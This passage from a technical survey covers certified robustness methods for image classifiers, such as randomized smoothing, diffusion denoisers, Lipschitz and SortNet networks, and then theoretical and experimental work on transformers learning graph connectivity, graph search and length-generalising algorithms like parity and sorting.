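The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base network may still misclassify an altered picture when no noise is added. The protection therefore requires a vote for every prediction, although a smaller vote is enough when no radius is needed. With 100 noisy copies, one ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause more abstentions by choosing a change just inside the radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

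### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds however the base network is trained, but the radius will be small unless the network classifies noisy pictures correctly. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, far larger than the changes the method protects against. Clean training pictures contain nothing like this, so Cohen and colleagues add noise of the same strength to them.

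In 2019, Salman and colleagues adapted adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches for a change to the picture that lowers the correct class's average score over several noisy copies, then trains the network on noisy copies of the altered picture. MACER needs no attack because it trains the network directly for a larger certified radius.

A third approach puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The two networks together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies to them without modification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) use a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to recover a picture x from a mixture

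√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

for many values of a. Dividing the mixture by √a gives the picture plus noise of variance (1 − a)/a, so a program can pick the value of a that matches σ. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, a is 0.8.

Carlini and colleagues apply their diffusion model only once, whereas diffusion models usually generate a picture in many small steps. The usual procedure adds fresh noise at each step and tends to introduce details that were not in the original, so the result may look realistic but show a different object. One pass gives a blurrier picture that the classifier labels correctly more often. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still in their tests on CIFAR-10, but it needed 35 passes for each noisy copy.

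The table lists the certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, that Carlini and colleagues compiled. A dash means they list no result. DRT trains several networks and combines their predictions.

| Training method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56 | – | 37 | 27 | 20 |
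| MACER (2020) | 57 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 14 |
| DRT (2021) | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Specially trained denoiser (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so the entries in a row don't all come from the same classifier. With the diffusion denoiser, accuracy on unaltered images is 82.8% at the noise level used for radius 0.5 and 60.0% at the noise level used for radius 3.

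The diffusion denoiser is far ahead at small radii. Carlini and colleagues claim to beat networks trained for smoothing up to a radius of 2, but in their table DRT is slightly better at 1.5 and 2. These differences are small, given a standard error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 test pictures. At radius 3, the diffusion denoiser is clearly worse than DRT, probably because it adds false details when the noise is strong. Some of its advantage at small radii comes from the classifier, which was trained on more data than ImageNet alone. On CIFAR-10, replacing a classifier trained on extra data with a smaller one trained only on CIFAR-10 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 55.7%. Fine-tuning the smaller classifier on denoised pictures raised certified accuracy to 63.8%.

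Sampling makes these certificates slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 samples per picture, which lowers the largest radius they can certify to about 3.2σ, but their networks are much larger. They report 1.5 seconds per noisy copy on an A100 GPU, and at that rate certifying one picture would take about four hours.

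To speed up certification, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification almost ten times as fast. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower bound on the true vote share, so a certificate based on such a calculation is valid only if it accounts for the error of the linear approximation.

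### Small changes to every pixel

The certificates in the section on interval bounds allow every pixel value to change by up to 2/255 or 8/255. The Euclidean length of such a change is at most the limit multiplied by √d, where d is the number of values in the picture. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so a limit of 2/255 gives a length of at most 0.43.

Carlini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier has 65.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, which covers all changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. This is about the same as AD-CERT's 65.08% at 2/255, and the smoothed classifier is 12 percentage points more accurate on unaltered pictures. The comparison isn't even, because the smoothed classifier started from a network trained on a much larger collection, and its certificates are statistical. At 8/255, changes can have a length of up to 1.74, and the same method certifies only 35.5% of pictures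 even at radius 1.

The conversion is much less favourable for large pictures. On ImageNet, a limit of 2/255 corresponds to a length of 3.04, and the diffusion denoiser certifies only 13.1% of pictures at radius 3. A limit of 8/255 corresponds to a length of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, so reaching 12.2 would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

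Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate stronger noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 picture into a 56-by-56 one and reduces σ from 3.2 to 0.8. But few classifiers would recognise a 56-by-56 picture with that much noise.

Using a different kind of noise doesn't remove the problem. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites four theoretical papers for the claim that smoothing can't give useful certificates when each value may change by more than an amount of order 1/√d.

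### Networks that cannot amplify a change

Another proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows that if h(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that get a certain class, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in x. Smoothing therefore produces a function with a known Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change to its input. Estimating this function requires sampling, but a Lipschitz network has the limit built into its layers, so one ordinary run gives an exact certificate.

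Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe how this works. Suppose the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant 1 for Euclidean length. A change of length r moves the score vector by at most r. The fastest way to close the gap between the two highest scores is to lower one and raise the other by r/√2 each, which closes it by √2·r. An input with margin m therefore keeps its predicted class under every change shorter than

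m / √2.

For example, a margin of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.283, just over 72/255. If the threat model instead limits the change in each pixel value to r, and the network has Lipschitz constant 1 under that measure of change, each score can move by up to r. The margin m can then shrink by up to 2r, so the radius is m/2.

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant for Euclidean length is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU has constant 1. Multiplying the constants can greatly overestimate the total. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the constants is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged. Researchers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.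 They have three main ways to obtain them:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pushes each weight matrix W towards being orthogonal. It competes with the usual loss, so the matrix ends up only nearly orthogonal, and the limit isn't strict.
- A formula can turn any matrix of free parameters θ into an orthogonal one, for example exp(θ − θᵀ). For two coordinates, this gives a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. The program must compute the formula and its gradient at every training step.
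- The optimiser can keep the weights orthogonal throughout. It removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink vectors, then moves along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of in a straight line.

All of this limits how fast the scores change, but a certificate is useful only if the margin is large. An ordinary network can increase its margins simply by enlarging its weights, while a Lipschitz network has to move its decision boundary away from the training examples. One suitable loss is

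max(0, √2·ε − margin).

This loss falls to zero once the example's certified radius reaches ε. A Lipschitz network may not be flexible enough to reach this radius on every example. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced the BRONet network, attributes the small margins of Lipschitz networks to their limited capacity.

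### Scaling up to ImageNet

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet on ImageNet. Their optimiser keeps the networks' matrices orthogonal. This requires a matrix exponential, which they can approximate with a few terms of a series because each step is small in large networks. The approximation leaves small errors, so after every pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

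LipNeXt also avoids the usual convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image's edges wrap around, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only when its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

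The table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images before the slash and certified accuracy after it, in percent. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius.

| Network | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet, 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet with generated training pictures | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
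| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's. At radius 36/255, it leads BRONet by 3.6 points, but the lead shrinks to 0.5 when BRONet trains on extra generated images. LipNeXt continued to improve with size, though slowly. In a test with 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

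Smoothing is still well ahead at radius 1, where even Cohen and colleagues' 2019 network certified 37% of 500 test pictures. Smoothing also appears to be ahead on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt network, trained with extra generated pictures, certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, while Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. However, a Lipschitz network's certificates need only one run of the network and have no sampling error.

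LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on products of the input's parts, so its output can change ever faster as the input grows, much as the slope of x² grows with x. Researchers have designed versions of attention with a bounded Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

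### Why SortNet sorts its inputs

A network that limits how much it amplifies changes in Euclidean distance may still be vulnerable to small changes in every pixel. BRONet is 81.6% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but only 21.0% accurate under attacks that change each value by up to 8/255. To limit the effect of such changes directly, each unit in a linear layer needs weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues show that this restriction prevents a network from computing very simple rules robustly.

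Suppose a unit has to detect whether at least one of 100 inputs is on, where 0 means off and 1 means on. A linear unit that treats all inputs equally gives each a weight of 0.01. When one input is on, the output is 0.01, so the best threshold is 0.005. Raising every input by 0.005 reaches that threshold. A unit that outputs its largest input changes from 0 to 1 when one input turns on, so its threshold can be 0.5, and it tolerates changes of almost 0.5 to every input.

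Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on networks built from the usual bounded linear layers and activation functions that act on one value at a time. For every non-constant rule that depends only on how many of d inputs are on, there is a dataset on which these networks achieve a certified radius of at most 1/(2d), however many layers they have. A different kind of Lipschitz function can achieve a radius of 1/2 on the same data.

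SortNet avoids this limit by sorting. Each unit adds a learned bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum. If no input changes by more than r, no value in the sorted list changes by more than r. The weights add up to at most 1, so the output also changes by at most r.

Sorting thousands of values for every unit would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues choose weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ:

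(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², and so on.

During training, the program can drop each value at random with probability ρ and take the largest one left. For values of 5, 3 and 1 and ρ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 3.375. Random dropping gives 5 half of the time, 3 a quarter of the time, 1 an eighth of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 3.375. With ρ = 0, the unit uses only the largest value, as in the earlier ℓ∞-distance net.

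For CIFAR-10, SortNet has six fully connected layers with 5,120 units each, and one pass through the training data takes 13 to 14 seconds on one GPU. Certifying a prediction at a radius of 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063. SortNet's predictions are both correct and certified on 40.39% of the test images, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 54.84%. Melis and colleagues' 2026 comparison still lists the 40.39% as the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, ahead of AD-CERT's 35.84%.

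At smaller radii, SortNet does worse than the best networks trained with interval bounds. Its certified accuracy at 2/255 is 56.94%, and it classifies only 67.72% of unaltered pictures correctly, which suggests that its layers are too restrictive for this easier threat model. On TinyImageNet with changes of up to 1/255, Zhang and colleagues added two ordinary layers after a SortNet and certified them with interval bounds. This combination had a certified accuracy of 18.18%, about 10 percentage points lower than AD-CERT.

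## Graph connectivity: choosing training data so that a transformer learns the algorithm

Lipschitz networks get their certificates from limits on what their layers can compute. But an architecture that can solve a task exactly may still learn a shortcut if the shortcut works well on the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) analyse an example in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, where a network has to work out which nodes of a graph are connected. They trace the shortcut to training graphs that are too hard for the network, and propose leaving those graphs out.

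A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of links joins them. Their distance is the number of links on the shortest such path, and the diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes. The transformer's input is a table A with a row and a column for each node. Entry (i, j) is 1 if nodes i and j are linked or i = j, and 0 otherwise. The transformer should give a positive score to every connected pair and zero to every other pair.

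An exact method is to multiply A by itself repeatedly. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ counts the walks of k steps from i to j, where a step may also stay in place, so it is positive exactly when the distance from i to j is at most k.

### Almost perfect on random graphs, wrong on two chains

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs, using each graph only once. Each graph had 20 nodes, and each pair of nodes had a link with probability 0.08. There are about 10⁵⁷ possible graphs of this size. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each node. In each layer, attention compares these lists and adds a weighted mixture of the other lists to each one.

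On new random graphs of the same kind, the networks got every pair right almost every time. The share of graphs with no errors fell to nearly zero both on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques (in a clique, every node links to every other). The cliques should have been easy, because the correct output has its positive entries exactly where A does. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers solved the problem.

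### Why each layer triples the reach

For the theory, Ye and colleagues use a simplified network called a disentangled transformer. Where a standard transformer adds each layer's output to the existing values, this one appends the output as new columns, so every intermediate result stays visible. It also omits the feed-forward layers and normalisation. Earlier work had shown how to rewrite any attention-only transformer in this form.

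For a graph with n nodes, the network starts with the table h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix. Each layer has a weight matrix W and computes

scores = ReLU(h W hᵀ),

new columns = (1/n) · scores · h,

where hᵀ is h with rows and columns swapped. The score for nodes i and k determines how much of node k's row the layer copies to node i. After the last layer, the network adds up all the n-by-n blocks of the table to get its output.

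With W set to the identity matrix, the first layer works as follows:

1. The scores are hhᵀ = I + A², because A is symmetric.
2. Multiplying the scores by h gives [I + A², A + A³].
3. The output of a one-layer network is therefore I + A + (I + A + A² + A³)/n.

This output is positive exactly for pairs at a distance of at most 3. After the first layer, the table contains A³, so the second layer's scores contain A⁶ and its new columns contain A⁹. Each layer turns the highest power Aᵐ into A³ᵐ, so a network with L layers reaches a distance of 3ᴸ.

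The same calculation applies to a chain of ten nodes, numbered from one end. At the start, node 1's row has positive entries for nodes 1 and 2, and node 3's row has them for nodes 2 to 4. These rows overlap at node 2, so the first layer extends node 1's row to node 4. After that layer, node 7's row covers nodes 4 to 10. It overlaps with node 1's row at node 4, so the second layer copies node 7's row to node 1, extending node 1's row to node 10.

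The score for the two ends of the chain is tiny because only one walk of nine steps joins them and the repeated division by n shrinks the score by a factor of n⁴, or 160,000 for n = 20. But it is still positive, while the score for two nodes on different chains is exactly zero. Training can increase the positive scores by enlarging the weights.

### The largest diameter a network can handle

Two layers can therefore handle two ten-node chains, which have diameter 9, so the simplified architecture does not cause the failure. Ye and colleagues also prove that 3ᴸ is the largest diameter the network can handle if no weight is negative and the graphs have at least (7/3)·3ᴸ + 2 nodes. For any choice of non-negative weights, the network then makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. For two layers, this means graphs with at least 23 nodes and a diameter of 10, the diameter of an eleven-node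 chain.

The proof has two cases. In the first, a two-layer network gives a positive score, inside one of its layers, to an unconnected pair of nodes in some graph. At most 12 nodes are needed to produce this score, so we can build a new graph that keeps these nodes and their links and arranges 11 others in a separate chain of diameter 10. The network has no negative weights to cancel the false score, so it also makes a mistake on the new graph. In the second case, the network never produces such a score. Each layer can then at most triple the distance over which information travels, and the network misses the connection between the two ends of an eleven-node chain.

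This limit also held in experiments, even though training allowed negative weights. Disentangled networks with two layers were at least 99% accurate for pairs at distances up to 9, and those with three layers for distances up to 27, but not beyond. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

### An algorithmic part and a heuristic part

How the nodes are numbered makes no difference to which of them are connected. Suppose every layer respects this, so that renumbering the nodes just renumbers the layer's results. Ye and colleagues prove that, with non-negative weights, each n-by-n block of W must then have the form

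a·I + b·J,

where J is a matrix of ones. A one-layer network for graphs with eight nodes has 256 weights, but in this form only eight numbers are free, an a and a b for each of four blocks.

The numbers a form the algorithmic part of the weights, which computes powers of A. The numbers b form the heuristic part, which uses node degrees. (A node's degree is its number of links, plus one here because A counts each node as linked to itself.) In the block that compares A with itself, the algorithmic part contributes a·A² to the scores. The heuristic part contributes b·AJA, whose entry for nodes i and k is

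b · (degree of i) · (degree of k).

In two separate cliques of ten nodes each, every node has degree 10. For a = b = 1, the algorithmic part gives a score of 10 to each pair in the same clique and 0 to each pair in different cliques. The heuristic part gives 100 to every pair, so it wrongly predicts that the cliques are connected.

Node degree is a shortcut in the sense used for image classifiers. In random graphs, two nodes with many links usually both belong to the largest connected component, so their degrees help predict whether they are connected. This relation no longer holds in the cliques.

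If every b is zero and no weight is negative, the network can give a positive score only to pairs within distance 3ᴸ. Anyone can check this condition by reading the weights, however the network was trained. When it holds, every pair the network labels connected is in fact connected, on any graph. The network may still miss connections, and we can't tell whether a new graph's diameter is small enough to rule this out without analysing its paths.

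### Which training graphs reward the heuristic

During training, the network's score z for a pair becomes a probability

φ = 1 − e^(−αz),

where α is a positive constant. The loss is the usual logarithmic one. For an unconnected pair, raising the score increases the loss at the constant rate α. For a connected pair, it lowers the loss at the rate

α(1 − φ)/φ,

which is 9α at φ = 0.1, α at φ = 0.5 and about 0.01α at φ = 0.99.

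A graph of two separate four-node cliques has 32 connected pairs and 32 unconnected ones, counting ordered pairs and each node paired with itself. Increasing b raises all 64 scores by the same amount. If all the connected pairs have the same probability φ, training on this graph increases b while φ is below 0.5 and decreases it when φ is above 0.5. This would explain why both parts of the weights grew early in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The early phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps, after which the heuristic part's share of the weights fell.

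When the graph is a single chain of eight nodes, all the nodes are connected, so the heuristic can't produce a false connection. Ten pairs of nodes are more than three steps apart, which is beyond the capacity of a one-layer network, so the algorithmic part gives them a score of zero. Their probability would also be zero and the loss infinite, so Ye and colleagues change the formula slightly to keep the probability at or above a small number ε. With ε = 0.01, raising the score of one of these pairs lowers the loss 99 times as fast as raising the score of an unconnected pair increases it. Only the heuristic can raise these scores, so the chain favours a larger b. The effect weakens as the probabilities rise, and training can end with a mixture of the two parts.

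This also shows why even a few graphs that are too hard can prevent a network from learning only the algorithm. If such graphs have any chance of occurring, the average loss of a purely algorithmic network grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the network with the lowest loss keeps at least some of the heuristic.

### What the training theorem assumes

Ye and colleagues combine these observations into a theorem about training. It assumes the following:

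- The training graphs are random, with a fixed probability for each link, and some of them are disconnected.
- No weight is negative, and every block of W has the form a·I + b·J from the start.
- The loss is the one above, with a penalty on the squares of the weights.
- Each step uses the gradient of the average loss over all possible graphs, with a small step size, and resets negative weights to zero.
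- A balance condition holds wherever training settles. Consider how the scores change when the heuristic weights grow in proportion to their current size. The resulting increase in loss from unconnected pairs must outweigh the decrease from connected pairs, on average over the training graphs.

Under the assumptions about the data, weights and loss, the average gradient has the same block form as the weights, so training preserves this form. Training can settle only at stationary points, where no small permitted change to the weights lowers the loss to first order. At these points, the balance condition implies that every b is zero.

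The balance condition in the paper's appendix needs a small correction. It requires the increase to be strictly larger than the decrease, but if every b is already zero, growing the heuristic weights in proportion changes nothing, so both are zero. As written, the condition therefore fails at the solution the theorem promises. Allowing equality fixes the argument, because the penalty on the weights still pushes any positive b towards zero.

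The corrected theorem rules out stationary points where the network still uses the heuristic even though the data penalise it. It doesn't establish that a given set of training graphs will satisfy the balance condition. Restricting training to graphs within capacity makes the condition more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it, because connected pairs with low probabilities can still favour the heuristic.

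The proof also doesn't rule out missed connections. According to a corollary, the network reaches its full capacity of 3ᴸ once every b is zero, but the lemma behind it shows only that the network never connects pairs more than 3ᴸ apart. If all the weights were zero, for instance, the output would be I + A, which has no false connections but finds only direct links. Such a solution would probably have a high loss, but the proof doesn't show this.

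Researchers can easily meet the first two assumptions when they generate the graphs and design the network. Standard transformers don't meet the assumption on the weights, and no practical training run averages over all possible graphs. The theorem suggests a remedy for standard transformers, but only experiments can show whether it works.

### Training only on graphs within capacity

The remedy is to remove every training graph whose diameter exceeds 3ᴸ. Whoever generates the graphs can compute their diameters along with the correct answers. This resembles discarding examples to balance groups, but the selection depends on how difficult an example is for a given network and requires no labels for the shortcut.

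Ye and colleagues first tested this on a one-layer disentangled network trained on 4,096 random eight-node graphs. They started from random weights and imposed neither the block form nor non-negative weights, but the weights still came close to the form a·I + b·J. They then split the sum of the squared weights into shares for the algorithmic and heuristic parts. When the diameter of the training graphs was not restricted, the trained network kept a mixture of the two. When the diameter was at most 3, the algorithmic part's share rose to nearly 100%, and the heuristic part did not grow.

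They also varied the largest diameter allowed in training and tested the networks on pairs of short chains:

- With a limit of 2, the network handled chains of length 2 but not of length 3.
- With a limit of 3, equal to its capacity, it did well on both.
- With a limit of 4, it struggled on both and began to rely on the heuristic.

Elsewhere the paper measures chains by the number of nodes, but these results make sense only if length here means the number of links. A chain of three nodes has a diameter of 2, so a network trained on graphs up to that diameter would have nothing new to learn from it.

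The first result shows that avoiding the heuristic isn't enough. The training set must also contain graphs at the limit of the network's capacity, or the network may not use its full reach. The gap in the proof about missed connections therefore matters in practice.

Training data don't have to be clean. When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small share of graphs beyond capacity, the network still made no mistakes on two separate chains. It performed perfectly as long as the algorithmic part's share was above roughly 90%. The criterion in the theory is stricter. In a one-layer network with non-negative weights, any positive b gives every pair a positive score and so produces errors on every disconnected graph.

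In the last experiment, Ye and colleagues returned to the standard two-layer transformers that had failed at the beginning. They trained one on random graphs with 20 nodes, keeping only graphs with a diameter of at most 9. This network learned to solve two separate chains of ten nodes, while the one trained on all graphs did not. The restriction also improved results on two cliques. No theorem covers these networks, so the evidence that the restriction helps them is entirely empirical.

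### Results that the theory leaves unexplained

The theory doesn't easily explain why adding layers failed to help in the original experiment. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, and a graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19, so none of the training graphs exceeds the network's capacity. Training on them therefore shouldn't favour the heuristic in the way that training on the eight-node chain does. The experiments with small diameters suggest that adding layers may have failed because no 20-node graph has a diameter as large as a three-layer network's capacity. If so, adding layers also requires larger training graphs.

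The theorem most clearly predicts a reward for the heuristic when a graph is connected and beyond capacity. Such graphs must be very rare in the original training data, because a graph with 20 nodes and a link probability of 0.08 has about four isolated nodes on average, and even one disconnects it. Most of the reward must therefore have come from long paths inside disconnected graphs. But training on these graphs also penalises false connections, so the theory can't determine their overall effect without knowing the balance between this penalty and the reward.

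*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a similar task, also found that the choice of training graphs was decisive. With practically unlimited generated examples, small transformers could learn to search a graph when the training distribution was right. Networks that reached 100% accuracy on suitable training graphs could search almost any graph correctly, but larger graphs made the task harder to learn.

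### Running the same layer more often

A network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed capacity, but a looped transformer can apply the same layer repeatedly. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a looped transformer trained with K loops runs for more loops on harder graphs.

Their input is a table P with links in the same places as A, scaled so that every row adds up to 1. Multiplying P by itself spreads each node's weight more and more evenly over its connected component. Let E be a table in which every entry is 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. After t loops, the network's table is

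E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E),

where γ depends on the weights. If γ is 1, the network computes exact powers of P, and each loop triples the reach. If γ is below 1, every loop also moves the table towards E, which connects all nodes equally. E plays a similar role to the heuristic part in Ye and colleagues' network.

Yang and colleagues prove that training converges to a single value of γ and give a formula for it. The value is slightly below 1 unless the K training loops spread the weights perfectly evenly on every training graph. Their theorem needs no balance condition, but it does assume attention without softmax, training on the average loss over all graphs, a symmetric starting point with positive coefficients, and a training distribution that doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered.

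In one example, a network trains with three loops on eight separate paths of four nodes each. It must then recognise two separate paths of 16 nodes each. The formulas give a γ of about 0.99998. After three loops, the graph-dependent part of the table still has 99.98% of its strength, so the bias is practically invisible in training. That falls to 61% after ten loops and 22% after eleven. The theorem guarantees correct answers on the longer paths with six to ten loops. With eleven, the formula gives false connections between the two paths.

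Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work, but it can make learning much slower. If γ starts at 0.96, the factor on the graph-dependent part is about 0.2 for four training loops and less than one in a million for six, at which point the training signal almost disappears. In Yang and colleagues' experiments from this starting point, networks with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight hardly improved. Starting γ closer to 1 made training with more loops effective.

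### Searching a graph step by step

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study a transformer that must find a path from a start node to a target in a directed graph, writing down its search one node at a time. It follows depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever it can and otherwise goes back a step, so the network must keep track of which nodes it has visited.

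They prove that the size of a one-layer transformer must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of nodes N, where size is the product of the number of attention heads, their width and the numerical precision. Two layers need only a size of order N log N. With k ≥ 3 layers, the network can look ahead a distance of up to 1 + 2^(k−3) before choosing a branch, which is 2 for three layers and 9 for six.

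Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient-based training can find the two-layer solution, and that the trained network works on graphs it was not trained on. As in the connectivity theorem, the result depends on carefully chosen training data, in this case a set of search examples that treats all node labels alike. They prove all their theoretical results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

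## Guarantees for inputs longer than those in training

Ye and colleagues had to match the training graphs to the network, because a transformer with L layers can only connect nodes up to 3ᴸ links apart. Many algorithms, such as the usual method for adding two numbers, work on inputs of any length. Training examples only go up to some maximum length, and a network may answer all of them correctly with a rule that fails on longer ones. Researchers therefore test for length generalisation, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. Passing such a test is good evidence that the network has learned an algorithm, but it can't rule out failure on inputs longer than those tested.

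### Two ways to compute parity

In the parity task, a network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and decides whether the number of ones is odd. This takes only one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. The same rule works for inputs of any length. A network that follows it is acting as a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol.

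A transformer handles all the symbols in parallel and has the same number of layers however long the row is. One layer could count the ones, and the next could convert the count k into the answer with the formula

k − 2R(k − 1) + 2R(k − 2) − 2R(k − 3),

where R is the ReLU function. For counts from 0 to 4, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so it is right on every row of up to four symbols. For five ones it gives −1 instead of 1, and for six it gives −2. Each additional length needs another term, and training on rows of four symbols provides no reason to learn it.

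Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use "shortcut" for any computation that replaces many sequential steps with far fewer parallel layers. Such a computation may be exact at the training lengths, but if it fails on longer inputs, it is also a shortcut in the sense used for image classifiers. Liu and colleagues prove that for "solvable" automata, the number of layers a transformer needs for inputs of a given length does not grow with that length. Solvable automata, which include parity, are roughly those built from counters that wrap around and memory cells that reset.

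They also found that standard training produces such parallel solutions for many kinds of automata, and that these solutions are brittle outside the training distribution. Guiding the transformer towards autoregressive solutions, which write down each state before computing the next, reduced this brittleness.

A recurrent network applies the same update to a hidden vector at every symbol, but it can still memorise its training data. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all rows of up to ten symbols and treated each distinct hidden vector as a state of an automaton. Early in training, this automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every row. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many remained, and the network then generalised to longer rows. In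 their tests, recurrent networks trained on short rows could solve rows of up to 10,000 symbols.

Their explanation is that the output varies smoothly with the hidden vector, so moving two nearby vectors together can be the fastest way to reduce the loss. In their approximate model, two states merge only if they require the same answer after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition. Merging also needs enough data and small initial weights, so the step-by-step architecture alone doesn't guarantee that the network learns the two-state rule.

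### Two sorting algorithms with the same training accuracy

The random starting weights can also decide which algorithm a transformer learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to output 16 different whole numbers in increasing order. All the networks they compared sorted new lists of 16 numbers perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks, which they call single-stage solutions, kept their full accuracy, while others, which they call two-stage solutions, dropped to almost zero. On longer lists, the intact two-stage networks remained almost perfect, but the single-stage networks failed.

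The cause seems to be the smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers in longer lists. For numbers from 1 to 128, the average gap is about 7.6 in a list of 16, 2 in a list of 64 and exactly 1 in a list of 128. Single-stage networks can't sort consecutive numbers even at the training length. But the chance that 16 random numbers from this range are consecutive is less than one in 10¹⁷, and training used about 246 million lists, so this weakness had practically no effect on the training loss.

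In the single-stage networks, attention spreads over several candidates for the next number, and later layers choose among them. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers received more than 4% of the attention, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of the two-stage networks. At eight times that length, the first-layer figures were 8.7 for the single-stage networks and 3.1 for the two-stage networks. In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps, and the second handles large ones. For gaps in between, the first layer appears to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the search.

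Gatmiry and colleagues could control which solution the networks reached by slightly changing the scale of the initial weights. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased the share to 100%, and raising only the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

This method doesn't transfer automatically to other tasks. When the researchers trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on long lists. The two-stage networks struggled on lists with many values close to the minimum, and such lists become more common as length increases. An engineer would therefore have to know which rare inputs become common at greater lengths before deciding which solution to favour. The study also proves nothing about either solution, so even the near-perfect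 two-stage networks may fail on some lists.

### Training on the intermediate steps

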